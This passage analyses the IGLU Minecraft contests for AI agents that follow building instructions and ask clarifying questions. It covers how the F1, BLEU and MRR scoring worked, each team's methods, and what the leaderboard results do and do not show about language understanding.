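Allowing shifts would also lose more of an instruction's meaning in the F1 score than in the reward. The reward compares whole scenes, so a building has to keep the row next to the stack to match all nine blocks. If the program compared only the four new blocks, it could move the western row five cells east, or move a row floating in a far corner of the zone, without moving the stack. Only the number, colour, shape and height of the new blocks would matter, so an agent could ignore "to the east of the highest block" except for the height it implies.

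This uncertainty affects how much we can infer from a team's score about its agent's understanding of space. An agent had to get directions right to do well if buildings were scored by position, but if the scoring allowed shifts, an agent that confused east and west could have done as well as one that did not.

### What a score reveals about intention

Frequent full matches by position are good evidence that an agent is finding the intended structures. An agent that picks one colour at random for the four blocks may be right once, but its chance of being right for ten such instructions in a row is about one in 60 million. An agent that managed this would have to be using other information, perhaps the colours already in the scene or the habits of the people who wrote the instructions.

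Low scores are harder to interpret. An agent that builds the red row scores 0, even though it got the number, place, direction and arrangement right and got only the colour wrong, which the writer left out. An agent that scatters four blocks around the zone also scores 0. To tell the two apart, someone would have to look at the buildings or give each instruction several acceptable targets, and the organisers stored only one.

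An agent that understands an instruction but guesses wrong about what it leaves open can score lower than one that builds the wrong number of blocks. A blue row across the eastern side of the top block, which the instruction also allows, shares one cell with the target and scores 0.25. This is higher than the red row's score, though both are reasonable readings of the instruction. The row of three scores 0.857, although the instruction asks for four blocks.

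These scores also affect whether an agent should guess when it is unsure. On the F1 score, a wrong building scores no lower than an untouched zone, so an agent always does at least as well by guessing. In 2021, by contrast, the red row earned a lower reward than doing nothing. A person who has to tear down four red blocks would probably have preferred the agent to leave the zone alone or ask.

An agent can even score higher on average by building something that nobody could have meant. Suppose an instruction leaves it equally likely that the four-block row should go east or west. An agent that picks one side will score 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.5. An agent that builds on both sides places eight blocks, which fits neither reading of the instruction, but it always scores at least 0.667. By F1, building both rows is the better choice unless the agent is more than two-thirds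 sure of the side.

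## What the building leaderboards showed

A team called Hybrid Intelligence won the 2021 Builder track with an agent that acted mostly at random, modified only to prefer colours mentioned in the chat. Kiseleva and colleagues report that it reached a completion rate of 0.365. The runner-up, NeuroAI, scored 0.34 with an agent trained to predict the target from the text and then build it. In 2022 the organisers scored the last step of each episode instead of the best one, and an agent trained as a single network won with an F1 score of 0.254. Because the measures differ, the lower 2022 figure does not mean that agents got worse.

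### Random actions in the right colours

Hybrid Intelligence trained a classifier to list the colours mentioned in the chat. Whenever the random agent was about to switch to another colour of block, the program usually replaced that colour with one picked at random from the list. With a small probability, ε, it kept the agent's choice, so the agent could still use a colour the classifier had missed.

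If the chat mentions only yellow and ε is 0.1 (a value invented for this example), the agent picks yellow at least nine times in ten, compared with one time in six for a purely random agent. With two colours the advantage is smaller, because the list does not record which colour goes where. If the Architect asks for a red row on a yellow column, the agent is just as likely to start a yellow row on a red column. It does not use numbers, directions or shapes from the chat.

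NeuroAI's agent had three trained parts. The first predicted the target grid from the conversation, using DistilRoBERTa, a small language model that the team left unchanged apart from an added output layer. The second, trained on pictures from random episodes, compressed the agent's view into a short code. The third, the policy, used that code and the predicted target to decide what to do next. The team trained the policy by reinforcement learning on an enlarged set of tasks, in an order they had designed.

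The two teams' scores differed by only 0.025, and the organisers published neither a margin of error nor the number of episodes, so the result does not show that random building worked better than NeuroAI's method. Because an agent could reach 0.365 while using language only to pick out colour names, a score at that level is no evidence that an agent understood where to build or what shape to make. Human judges who watched videos of the two agents also preferred the one that built randomly.

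The scoring favoured a random agent because it counted the best structure that appeared at any point in an episode. It may also have given credit for blocks that no agent had placed. Kiseleva and colleagues describe an empty building zone, but they also mention fixed initial states for the evaluation. If some episodes began with part of the target in place, an agent's highest score could have come before it did anything. In the example of the yellow stack and the blue row, an agent that never moved would have scored 0.56, since five of the nine blocks were already there. The organisers gave no completion rate for an idle agent or for the plain random agent, so it is unclear how much of the 0.365 came from the colours.

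The organisers' sample Builders struggled even though each could memorise the one structure it trained on. Two that worked from the grid built only the simplest targets, such as an L-shape of five blocks. One that worked from pictures placed 12 of 18 blocks correctly after 20 million practice steps. Another got similar results from pictures in 2 million steps by learning a model of the environment.

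### The Architect track

No team beat the sample program in the 2021 Architect task, which was to produce the Architect's next message. The organisers took two versions of this program from work by Narayan-Chen and colleagues. The simpler version used only the conversation, while the fuller one also used information about the blocks, both across the whole zone and in a smaller area.

The organisers scored the messages with BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts how many of a program's words and short phrases also occur in a human's text. BLEU-1 counts single words, and BLEU-4 also counts sequences of up to four words. The organisers separately checked some words that matter for building, such as colours and spatial terms. The scores below are out of 100.

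| Sample Architect | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 | Colour words: precision / recall | Spatial words: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 15.3 | 2.8 | 8.1 / 17.0 | 9.3 / 8.6 |
| Conversation and blocks | 15.7 | 2.9 | 14.9 / 28.7 | 8.7 / 8.7 |

Information about the blocks made the program much better at naming the right colours but no better at using the right spatial words. Similarly, the winner of the Builder track used the colours and ignored the directions.

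Low BLEU scores do not prove that the messages were bad instructions. "Put four blue ones on the right side" and "now add a row of 4 blue blocks going east" have few words in common but might lead to the same building. The organisers did not test whether a Builder could have followed the program's messages.

### How the 2022 sample Builder worked

For the second contest, the organisers wrote a sample Builder that could attempt structures it had not been trained on. They announced in AIcrowd's *New Multitask Hierarchical Baseline for RL Task and additional $1,500 prizes* that it "fully solves the IGLU RL task". They meant that it covered every stage from the sentence to the finished blocks, although it got most of the blocks wrong. *Learning to Solve Voxel Building Embodied Tasks from Pixels and Natural Language* describes the Builder's three parts.

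The language module turned the Architect's text into a list of blocks. It used T5-large, a 770-million-parameter language model that is small compared with those researchers later tried on these instructions. The organisers trained it to translate instructions into simple commands. For "stack four yellow blocks, one atop the other", the commands were "put initial yellow block", "put yellow 1 upper", "put yellow 2 upper" and "put yellow 3 upper". A parser then converted the commands into a grid.

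The organisers made training examples from recorded dialogues by deleting everything the Builder had typed, including questions, and joining the Architect's messages between one set of building actions and the next. If a Builder had asked "Which colour?" and the Architect had answered "blue", the model received only "blue", attached to the earlier instruction. It could learn to use the answer, but not that the instruction had been unclear without it.

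The organisers multiplied the examples by swapping colours in every possible way. An instruction with one colour has six versions, and one with two colours has 30. This taught the model that "build a row" means the same thing for red blocks as for blue ones. It also removed any patterns in the human players' colour choices, though such patterns could have helped an agent guess a colour that the Architect left out.

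The authors say the module's biggest shortcoming is that it lacks information about the current state of the world. An instruction to build east of "the highest block" is hard to carry out without the positions of the blocks. As a partial remedy, they gave the model the previous three instructions and the commands for each. The model could then work out where the highest block was if one of those instructions had placed it.

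The transfer module was a set of fixed rules that ordered the blocks from bottom to top and from left to right, so that blocks already placed would not obstruct the agent. For a floating block, the agent had to build a tower with that block at the top, build a second tower to stand on while it removed the supports, and then take down the second tower. A block floating above three empty cells therefore required four placements and three removals, plus the work on the second tower. If the agent ran out of time with the supports still standing, its F1 score for this block would be 0.4 instead of 1.

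The policy module moved the agent and handled one block at a time, without receiving any text. The organisers trained it on randomly generated structures and gave it an extra action to signal that a block was finished, which earned a reward of 1 when used correctly. The transfer module then supplied the next block.

In *NeurIPS 2022*, AIcrowd's guide to the sample Builder's code, the organisers told teams they could succeed without changing the trained policy, to encourage them to work on the other two parts.

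### The 2022 results

Only three of the 15 teams beat the sample Builder. Kiseleva and colleagues give these results for them in their retrospective:

| Team | Submissions | Average episode length (steps) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy Iglu | 89 | 391 | 0.331 | 0.264 | 0.254 |
| FelipeB | 18 | 283 | 0.335 | 0.153 | 0.178 |
| Chuang | 31 | 294 | 0.303 | 0.138 | 0.156 |
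| Sample Builder | – | 281 | 0.256 | 0.134 | 0.150 |

The public leaderboard on AIcrowd shows five more teams between 0.138 and 0.149, just below the sample Builder. They may have submitted the organisers' program with few changes. The remaining seven scored between 0.022 and 0.053. In the organisers' own tests, on different tasks, an agent that acted at random scored 0.039, so these seven probably did little better than chance. The sample Builder scored 0.258 in those tests, so building at random was no longer a way to win.

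Happy Iglu's winning agent and FelipeB's agent had almost the same precision, with about one in three of their changes correct. Happy Iglu's agent had higher recall, making about 26 per cent of the required changes compared with about 15 per cent for FelipeB's. For a single task, recall divided by precision gives the number of changes the agent made as a share of the number required. Applying this to the averages gives a rough figure of 80 per cent for Happy Iglu and 46 per cent for both FelipeB and Chuang. Happy Iglu's agent seems to have won by building more, and it also kept working for about 100 steps longer.

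### What the winners changed

The Happy Iglu team ignored the organisers' advice and replaced the whole sample Builder with one network that chose the agent's next action directly from the text and the picture. A language model called COCO-LM turned each instruction into a list of numbers, and an image network did the same for the picture. The team added a compass reading and a count of colours. A transformer, the type of network behind most modern language models, combined this information with the agent's earlier observations. Those observations helped because the agent could see only the blocks in front of it and had to remember the rest.

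During training, when the rules allowed it, Happy Iglu gave the complete building zone and the target to the network's value function. The value function estimates how much reward is still to come, and a trained agent can act without it. The team also rewarded the agent for its F1 score and trained the network to reconstruct the grid from its observations.

FelipeB kept the sample Builder's design but replaced T5 with PEGASUS, a language model trained to summarise text. A Builder must often turn a few lines of chat into a short list of blocks, so training on summarisation could plausibly help. FelipeB trained the model with ten earlier Architect messages as context, but got the best results by giving it the entire available history during the evaluation.

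Chuang replaced the language module with a video diffusion model, which generates a clip by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. The model treated a structure as a clip of nine frames, each showing one horizontal layer of 11 by 11 cells. It generated all the blocks together, whereas T5 generated them one after another and could not correct an early mistake.

Chuang also gave the model the starting grid along with the instruction, which addressed T5's biggest shortcoming. But the rules did not let an agent read the grid during the evaluation, so Chuang's agent had to explore the zone and reconstruct the blocks from what it saw. The model outperformed T5 in the team's own tests but scored only 0.006 higher than the sample Builder in the contest. Kiseleva and colleagues suggest that the agent may have had difficulty reconstructing the starting grid. If so, the model could have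 interpreted an instruction correctly for a scene that differed slightly from the real one.

The organisers awarded their research prizes to Happy Iglu and Chuang.

### Misread instructions and misplaced blocks

An agent can fail because it doesn't know what to build, or because it knows but can't place the blocks. The F1 score does not separate these failures. To separate them for their own sample Builder, the organisers gave a policy the correct target in one test and gave the language module's predictions to a perfect builder in another.

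In their plan for the second contest, Kiseleva and colleagues report testing an early version of the policy on randomly generated structures. It received the target grid directly, so it did not have to interpret instructions. It placed or removed a single block successfully in almost 90 per cent of attempts but completed only 25 per cent of structures.

These figures fit together if small errors accumulate. An agent with a 90 per cent chance of success on each block has a 66 per cent chance of completing a row of four without an error, and about a 25 per cent chance with 13 blocks. The guide to the sample Builder describes a similar effect during training. Success on single blocks levelled off after about 500 million steps, and only then did success on whole structures begin to rise. For 13 blocks, an improvement from 95 to 98 per cent on each one would raise the chance of a complete structure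 from 51 to 77 per cent. (The percentages in this example are invented.)

An agent can therefore understand the instruction and still leave a building unfinished or faulty. But this problem alone cannot explain F1 scores as low as those in the contest, because F1 gives credit for every correct block. An agent that puts nine blocks in the right cells and one in the wrong cell has failed to complete a ten-block structure, but its F1 score is 0.9. The early policy also had an easier job than the contest agents, because it received its own position and the current grid as numbers, while they had to rely on the picture.

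The second test is more informative about the low scores. *Learning to Solve Voxel Building Embodied Tasks from Pixels and Natural Language* compares the sample Builder with a perfect builder that places exactly the blocks the language module has predicted. Any remaining errors must come from the predictions or from the data. The organisers' guide on AIcrowd has a similar comparison from an earlier test:

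| Structures | Sample Builder (2022 paper) | Perfect builder (2022 paper) | Sample Builder (AIcrowd) | Language module alone (AIcrowd) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.305 | 0.428 | 0.290 | 0.334 |
| With floating blocks | 0.071 | 0.118 | 0.233 | 0.292 |
| With diagonal neighbours | 0.072 | 0.089 | 0.161 | 0.242 |
| "Tricky" | 0.021 | 0.104 | 0.251 | 0.295 |
| Tall | 0.173 | 0.366 | 0.243 | 0.322 |
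| All | 0.204 | 0.270 | 0.258 | 0.313 |

In the paper, the sample Builder scored 0.204 overall, and perfect control raised this to only 0.270 out of 1. Most of the loss therefore came from the list of blocks. Without a human score for comparison, nobody can tell how much of that loss came from unclear or mistaken instructions.

Control mattered more for some structures. The paper calls the perfect builder only "marginally better", but it scored more than twice as high on tall structures and five times as high on "tricky" ones, which have hidden blocks or a required building order. Its score on tricky structures was still only 0.104. The paper also reports that the agent had problems when part of the structure was already there, which matters because agents in the contest could start that way too.

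The two tests give very different scores for some types of structure. For tricky ones, the sample Builder scored 0.021 in the paper and 0.251 in the guide, possibly because the language modules were trained on different data. According to the guide, the organisers trained theirs on IGLU's own multi-turn games, while the paper's version was trained on the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus and only tested on IGLU's data. Some of the structures, or the style of the instructions, may therefore have been in the training data for the guide's version. In both tests, better control alone would have added only five to seven points out of 100.

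A better reader could have raised the score far more. The trained policy kept about 76 per cent of the score that the perfect builder got from the same predictions. If it kept the same share with perfect predictions, the sample Builder would score about 0.76. This estimate is rough, because correct targets might be harder to build than the predicted ones, but it suggests that reading the instructions was the main obstacle.

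### Better text, nearly the same buildings

FelipeB's result seems to contradict this. Kiseleva and colleagues report that the new language model and better settings raised the BLEU score of the commands from 0.3 to 0.95, on a scale from 0 to 1, but the whole agent's F1 score rose only from 0.150 to 0.178. If a BLEU score of 0.95 meant that 95 per cent of the blocks were right, and the policy kept 76 per cent of the score, the agent should have reached about 0.72.

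One explanation is that FelipeB's data split inflated the BLEU score. A validation set should be separate from the training examples, but the split behind the best model in the contest put recoloured copies of training examples in it. A model trained on "build a red row of four" could then handle "build a blue row of four" by reusing the memorised answer with a different colour. When FelipeB kept all versions of an example on the same side of the split, the improvement in BLEU was inconsistent.

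The figure of 0.95 probably came from the faulty split, though the retrospective does not say so outright. The contest score is more trustworthy, since FelipeB had no access to the hidden tasks. It shows a real but small improvement, mainly in precision, which rose from 0.256 to 0.335. The model trained on the faulty split also did best on the hidden tasks, perhaps because it had seen some version of nearly every example in training.

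BLEU is also a poor measure of a building. The four commands for the yellow stack contain 16 words. If the model gets only the last word wrong and puts the top block to one side, the BLEU score is still about 0.93, but the F1 score is 0.75 because one of the four blocks is in the wrong cell. An error near the start can do much more damage, because the commands give positions relative to the first block. "Put initial yellow block" does not say where in the zone the block should go. If the agent puts it in the wrong place, the BLEU score can still be 1, but the whole stack would be in the wrong cells and have an F1 score of 0 when scored by position.

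The jump in BLEU is therefore weak evidence that FelipeB's model had nearly solved the language problem and that poor control held the agent back. To test this, FelipeB or the organisers would have had to run the model's predictions for the hidden tasks through a perfect builder. The retrospective reports no such test for any of the winners. The test was impossible for Happy Iglu because its network chose actions without first producing a list of blocks.

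### The two disqualified entries

Two submissions nearly supplied their own perfect builder. Both replaced the trained policy in the sample Builder with a fixed routine. The routine first moved the agent into a corner, which it could do reliably because the environment limited where the agent could go. It then placed the blocks through a programmed series of actions, without using the picture or any other observation.

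The organisers disqualified both entries for breaking the rule against using special properties of the environment during the evaluation. The draft rules had explicitly allowed agents with hand-written behaviour, so a fixed routine was probably acceptable in itself. This one broke the rule by using the boundary of the simulated world to establish the agent's position. The method would not have worked in a larger or differently shaped space, and the organisers wanted agents that learned to act on what they observed.

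The routine did not help an agent work out from the text which blocks to place, and an agent using it would have built a wrong plan as reliably as a right one. Kiseleva and colleagues do not give the two entries' scores, which could have shown how well an agent did on the hidden tasks when almost all of its remaining errors came from misreading the instructions.

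## The 2022 contest in asking clarifying questions

Programs in the question task decided whether each instruction was clear enough to carry out and, for each unclear one, ranked a list of questions that people had written. They built nothing, unlike Builders, which had to act on every instruction. A ranking scored well if the question a human reader had asked came near the top. The winning team, craftsmanfly, scored 0.751 out of 1 for identifying unclear instructions and 0.596 for ranking questions.

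The organisers took this division from ClariQ, an earlier contest about clarifying questions in conversations on any subject (Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues, *Building and Evaluating Open-Domain Dialogue Corpora*, 2021). ClariQ had an automatic stage and one in which people conversed with the programs, but IGLU's question task was scored only automatically. AIcrowd announced trials with people for the building task but not for this one.

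### Picking a question instead of writing one

Kiseleva and colleagues planned for programs in the second contest to write their own questions. They intended to compare each question with the one a human wrote, using BLEU, the word-overlap measure from the 2021 Architect task, and word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar meanings. "What colour?" and "Which shade should I use?" share no words, so BLEU would not score them as similar, but a comparison of their embeddings might.

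The contest used ranking instead. *IDAT* gives three reasons: writing a good question is difficult, finding one in an existing pool is more manageable, and researchers have better-established ways to evaluate rankings than generated text, which is hard to evaluate because a scene may have several correct questions. But ranking had the same problem in this contest, because only one question in the pool counted as correct.

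According to AIcrowd, for each unclear instruction the training file gave the number of the question its reader had asked and a list of other questions to rank it against. All came from one bank of human questions, so a program had to identify which question a particular person had asked about a particular scene, rather than write its own.

### Measuring when to ask

The first part used the F1 score again, but for labels instead of blocks. A program gets one F1 score for the label "clear" and another for "unclear". The two common ways to average them are a macro average, which counts both equally, and a weighted average, which counts each in proportion to the number of instructions in its class.

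The choice matters because most instructions are clear. The test set has 1,129 clear instructions and 164 unclear ones, so a program that always answers "clear" would score as follows:

| Measure | Score for always answering "clear" |
|---|---|
| Share of correct answers | 0.873 |
| F1 for clear instructions | 0.932 |
| F1 for unclear instructions | 0 |
| Weighted average F1 | 0.814 |
| Macro average F1 | 0.466 |

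The contest used the macro average. AIcrowd warned that the measures might change after the warm-up phase, but *IDAT* still names the macro average two years later. The results also suggest it was used, since the winners' best F1 score was 0.766. If that were a weighted average, every winner would have done worse than a program that never asks a question.

A classifier with a macro F1 score around 0.75 still makes many mistakes. For example, it might ask about 150 of the 1,293 instructions, 90 of them unclear and 60 clear, and miss the other 74 unclear instructions. Its F1 score would be 0.573 for unclear instructions and 0.941 for clear ones, which average to 0.757. The third-best classifier had the same score, although its mix of mistakes may have been different. The classifier in the example would be right about 89.6 per cent of instructions, only slightly more than the 87.3 per cent it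 would get right by always answering "clear".

It is also doubtful that a second human reader would have scored higher. If two readers mark the same share of instructions as unclear, and one is scored against the other's labels, the result depends only on alpha, Krippendorff's measure of agreement:

macro F1 = (1 + alpha) ÷ 2

If the "fair" agreement that *IDAT* reports means an alpha of 0.21 to 0.40, a second reader would score between 0.61 and 0.70, lower than the organisers' sample program. The programs could score higher without understanding the instructions better than people do, because they had learned from 6,843 labelled examples and could pick up the readers' habits, such as how much vagueness they usually tolerated. The agreement estimate also comes from a small sample.

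### Measuring what to ask

The second part used MRR@20, which depends on how high the program places the recorded question:

MRR@20 = average of (1 ÷ rank of the recorded question), counting 0 if the rank is below 20th place

Suppose a program ranks questions for three unclear instructions. For the instruction that doesn't state the colour of four blocks, it ranks the recorded question, "Which color blocks?", first and scores 1. It ranks the recorded question fourth for the second instruction, scoring 0.25, and 25th for the third, scoring 0 because only the top 20 count. The program's MRR@20 is the mean of these scores, (1 + 0.25 + 0) ÷ 3, or about 0.417.

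The measure gives credit for second and third choices, but a Builder that asks one question will ask only its first. The winning score of 0.596 means the program ranked the recorded question first for between 19.2 and 59.6 per cent of the unclear instructions. The share would be 19.2 per cent if all the other recorded questions were in second place, and 59.6 per cent if they were all outside the top 20. The winning program would therefore have asked something other than the recorded question for at least four unclear instructions in ten.

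The contest scored the two parts separately, so neither score shows how often a program both asked at the right time and picked the right question. Mohanty and colleagues had pointed out in 2022 that their data could be used to evaluate both steps together. In the example above, the program asks about 90 of the 164 unclear instructions. If it then put the recorded question first 60 per cent of the time, it would ask the recorded question for about 54 of the 164, or one in three.

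### Sample programs and results

The organisers used BERT, a language model from 2018, to decide when to ask, and trained it further on labelled instructions. Its input included only the text, not the blocks. They used BM25, a long-established search-engine formula, to choose the question. BM25 gives a question points for each word it shares with the instruction, with more for rare words, and adjusts for the question's length.

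Kiseleva and colleagues report these results in their retrospective:

| Team | Submissions | What to ask (MRR@20) | When to ask (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| craftsmanfly | 74 | 0.596 | 0.751 |
| try1try | 39 | 0.592 | 0.766 |
| FelipeB | 54 | 0.550 | 0.761 |
| Sample programs | – | 0.341 | 0.732 |

Nineteen teams beat the sample program at deciding when to ask, but only ten beat it at choosing the question. Kiseleva and colleagues conclude that choosing the question is harder. The counts are weak evidence for that conclusion because they also depend on how strong each sample program was. The best team beat BERT, the sample program for deciding when to ask, by only 0.034, so a small change could be enough to beat it. The best team at choosing the question beat its sample program, BM25, by 0.255.

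### How the F1 bands decided the winner

So that teams would not spend time on tiny gains in F1, the organisers divided the scores into seven bands, starting at 0, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.90. A team with an F1 score of 0.82 counted as having 0.75, the bottom of its band. The leaderboard ranked teams by band and used MRR only to order those in the same band.

All three winners had F1 scores in the band from 0.75 to 0.85, so they were ranked by MRR. craftsmanfly came first because its MRR was 0.004 higher than try1try's. With 164 unclear instructions, moving one recorded question from third to first in a ranked list would make about that much difference. First prize was $4,000 and second prize was $1,500.

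craftsmanfly's F1 score of 0.751 was only 0.001 above the bottom of the 0.75 band. For the example program that scores 0.757, missing one more unclear instruction lowers the score by about 0.0025. If craftsmanfly's mistakes followed a similar pattern, one more miss would have put it in the band below. The first ten teams in the question task on AIcrowd's combined leaderboard were all in the 0.75 band, so craftsmanfly would then have finished tenth at best, despite having the highest MRR among the winners.

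The order would also have been different without bands. Shi, Ramos and colleagues list the teams by unrounded F1 in *When and What to Ask Through World States and Text Instructions* (2023), a report on their own entry. Their entry came third with 0.757, behind try1try and FelipeB, and craftsmanfly had the lowest score of the seven teams listed. All seven scored between 0.751 and 0.766.

The bands worked as the organisers intended. A team that had reached 0.75 would have needed another 0.10 to gain anything from a better classifier, so working on the questions made more sense. But the final order is almost no evidence of which team was best at knowing when to ask.

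### Telling the program about the blocks

Some instructions are unclear only because of the blocks already in the zone. The strongest teams therefore gave their programs information about those blocks as well as the instruction text, mostly by describing the scene in sentences.

Mohanty and colleagues give an example of the input to a program that scored 0.761 for deciding when to ask, the same as FelipeB. The example describes a structure of 15 blocks on four levels and lists the number of blocks of each colour on every level (for instance, "At level 0, there are 3 green blocks"). The program attached this description to the instruction and passed both to a language model. The counts can help the model detect when a question is needed, for example when the instruction refers to "the red block" but the structure has four red blocks.

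The description does not give any block's position within its level. Three green blocks in a row would be described the same way as three in different corners, so the model cannot check whether "the leftmost green block" refers to a single block.

Shi and colleagues gave their classifier the full grid, representing each of the 1,089 cells by seven numbers, one for an empty cell and one for each colour. The classifier processed neighbouring cells together to find local patterns and used BERT to process the dialogue. It then connected words with cells in both directions using attention, a method by which a network weighs how relevant the parts of its input are to one another. It ignored cells where the rules would not allow a block. The team adapted this design from *Learning to Execute Actions or Ask Clarification Questions* (2022), by Shi, Feng and Lipani, whose model decides whether a Builder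 should ask or build.

The full grid gave a score of 0.757, slightly lower than the 0.761 for counts of colours by level. Both were only a little better than the 0.732 BERT scored from text alone. If the programs made the same mix of mistakes as in the earlier example, the 0.029 gain from colour counts would mean recognising about 12 more of the 164 unclear instructions. The organisers give no margin of error for these scores. The results show no benefit from knowing where the blocks were, although many of the readers' questions were about position.

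The best program for choosing questions in the contest used even less of the scene, and was not told where any of the blocks stood. Mohanty and colleagues describe a program with an MRR@20 of 0.596, which matches craftsmanfly's score. Its designers wanted to avoid repeating details that the model could memorise, and found that it coped better with new examples when they told it about blocks of only one colour, picked at random. A typical input began with "state: There are nine green blocks" and continued with the instruction.

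### Getting more out of 892 questions

The training set had only 892 unclear instructions, each with one question. A large language model can memorise that many examples instead of learning what they have in common, so the teams looked for ways to get more use out of the data.

Many of them used Easy Data Augmentation, which varies a sentence by replacing words with synonyms, inserting words, swapping two words or deleting some at random. Teams also replaced colours and cut instructions into segments. These methods are risky for a task about missing information. If a program deletes "blue" from "place four blue blocks on the tower" and keeps the label "clear", it trains the model to treat an instruction without a colour as clear. The retrospective does not report whether teams tried to prevent this.

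Some teams first trained their models on other conversations about building, including the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus and IGLU's multi-turn games. Training on thousands of these messages helps a model learn how people describe rows, towers and corners, even if the messages aren't labeled as clear or unclear.

Another common choice was the Fast Gradient Method, a form of adversarial training. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. During training, the method works out which small change to those numbers would increase the model's error fastest, and makes that change:

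change = ε × g ÷ |g|

Here g is the gradient, the direction in which the error rises most steeply, |g| is its length, and ε sets the size of the step. The model then has to answer correctly for both the original and the altered input. Memorising exact sentences tends to fail on altered inputs, so the model has to rely on broader patterns. Kiseleva and colleagues say the method showed "superior performance", but they do not report how much it or any other technique contributed.

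The program that scored 0.596 learned to rank questions by comparing the recorded question for each instruction with a sample of others from the pool. Training raised the recorded question's score and lowered the others' scores, treating them all as wrong. If the sample for the four blocks included "What color should they be?", which somebody had asked about another instruction, training would lower its score even though it fits as well as the recorded question.

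### Word matching and its limits

Shi and colleagues tried to improve on BM25 by tuning its two settings, ignoring capitalization and punctuation, and adding a rule for questions that shared no words with the instruction. The rule put the shortest of these first, because short questions tend to be general and fit more instructions. This brought their MRR@20 to 0.388.

Neural networks trained for web search did worse. One network turned the instruction and the question into separate lists of numbers, compared them, and scored 0.222. Re-sorting its results with a second network that read each pair together raised the score to 0.280. Re-sorting BM25's results with the second network gave 0.306, so the network moved the right question down more than up. The team also trained its own network to re-sort BM25's results but found that it had too few training examples.

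They wrote that they did not yet know why simple word matching worked best. One likely reason is that readers often reuse the writer's words. Someone told to destroy two purple blocks asked "Which two purple blocks need to be destroyed?", and few other questions in the pool would share so many words with that instruction. Word matching helps much less with the instruction about the four blocks. "Which color blocks?" shares only the word "blocks" with it, because the question is about something the writer left out. The rule about short questions may have helped with cases like this.

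The winners' results show that neural networks trained on building instructions could do much better than word matching. But the networks, too, could gain by finding traces of the original scene. Mohanty and colleagues describe another program, which scored 0.536. It combined ten versions of a network and then removed unlikely questions from the list. If neither the instruction nor the scene had anything blue, it removed questions that mentioned blue. It could also remove questions that shared no words with the instruction.

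These shortcuts help a system find one person's question in a pool of questions about hundreds of different scenes, but they would help a Builder much less. A Builder that writes its own questions has no reason to mention a blue block that isn't there, and it still has to work out what the instruction leaves unclear. Some of the improvement from 0.341 to 0.596 may therefore come from better matching of questions to scenes, but the published scores do not show how much.

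### Good questions marked wrong

Every question in the pool except the recorded one counted as wrong, even if it would have been just as useful. Mohanty and colleagues acknowledge that these judgements were sparse.

One writer, for example, wanted a rectangle filled with purple blocks, with the same width and height as "the blue shape". The reader could not tell which side of the blue shape to build it on. Another reader might have asked what colour the outline should be, or how far from the blue shape the rectangle should stand. A program that ranked either question first would lose at least half the credit for this instruction.

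A program can also lose credit by choosing a question with the same meaning. Colour was one of the most common subjects, so the pool probably contained many versions of "Which color blocks?", and the organisers do not mention merging them. Suppose ten versions fit an instruction equally well. A program that understands exactly what is missing puts all ten at the top but has no way to tell which one the reader wrote. The recorded version is equally likely to be in any of the ten places, so the expected score is:

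(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10) ÷ 10 = 0.293

This is lower than BM25's average of 0.341. With five versions, the expected score is 0.457, and with two it is 0.75. A program could score higher by guessing the reader's wording, which is unrelated to what the writer of the instruction meant.

A low MRR is therefore poor evidence that a program asks bad questions. The organisers could have shown people each program's first choices, along with the instruction and the scene, and asked whether they were reasonable. With 164 unclear instructions in the test set, this would have taken 492 judgements for the three winners. The organisers report no such test. They also report no human score for the ranking, so it is unclear how high a second reader would have placed the first reader's question.

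### The cost of asking

A Builder can fail to ask about an unclear instruction and build the wrong structure, or it can interrupt someone with a question about a clear one. The contest rules set no penalty for either mistake, but scoring by macro F1 implicitly penalizes both.

For the example program that asks 150 questions, missing one more unclear instruction lowers the score by 0.0025, and asking one more needless question lowers it by 0.0011, so a missed question counts about twice as much as a needless one. That ratio comes from the number of instructions in each class and the program's other answers, not from asking the people giving instructions how much each mistake would bother them.

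Suppose that a wrong building causes ten times as much trouble as an unnecessary question, a ratio invented for illustration. A Builder should then ask whenever the chance of getting the building wrong is above 10 per cent. To raise its contest score, however, the program in the example should ask only when the chance that the instruction is labelled "unclear" is above about 32 per cent. If both chances are 20 per cent, the program would score higher by not asking, even though the person would be better off with a question.

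The measure also treats all missed questions alike. A program earned the same credit for spotting that the colour of one block was unclear as for spotting that the position of a 20-block tower was unclear. But the person can have a block of the wrong colour replaced in a moment, while a misplaced tower might have to be rebuilt completely.

### Questions without answers

The training file that AIcrowd describes had no column for answers to the clarifying questions. A team could train a program to find the question "How many yellow blocks should be built?" but could not learn from the file how many the writer wanted.

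The organisers could have recovered many of the missing answers from the record of what each writer had built, which shows the colour, number and position of every block. They could then have given those answers to a Builder and compared its buildings with those it made from the instruction alone. A question would have earned credit for helping the Builder, whether or not it matched the one the reader had asked. The comparison would also have shown which of the programs' first-choice questions left the building unchanged.

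Few teams could have tried this themselves. According to AIcrowd's combined leaderboard, only five of the 15 teams in the building task also had a score in the question task. Happy Iglu, which won the building task, came 30th in the question task. FelipeB was the only team in the top three of both, but its Builder could not ask questions, and there was nobody to answer its question program.

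## What human judges added

In 2021, three judges watched videos of the two best Builders and gave 88 per cent of their votes to Hybrid Intelligence, which had also won on the automatic score. Mechanical Turk workers tested the 2022 agents in 45 pairs of games, instructing one agent and then another. They preferred Happy Iglu's agent, which had won the contest, by a small margin, but their comments suggest that no agent ever completed a structure.

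### The evaluation the organisers planned

Kiseleva and colleagues planned to base the final results of the first contest on scores from human players. They would put the three best entries for each task into Minecraft, where players would build with them. At least five people would take part in double-blind trials, in which neither the player nor the person running the game knows whose agent is playing. The organisers would announce the winners only after these trials, even if that meant waiting until after the conference. They listed human evaluation among their measures against cheating, presumably because a team can tune an agent to a known formula more easily than to strangers' opinions. They had not yet decided how the players would score the agents.

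Their plan for the Architect task was more detailed. Each program would guide three people through three structures of increasing difficulty, and they would rate how natural its language was and how accurate its instructions were. These nine games per program would have tested whether people could build from its messages, which counting matching words does not measure. The organisers' report on the contest gives no results from these games.

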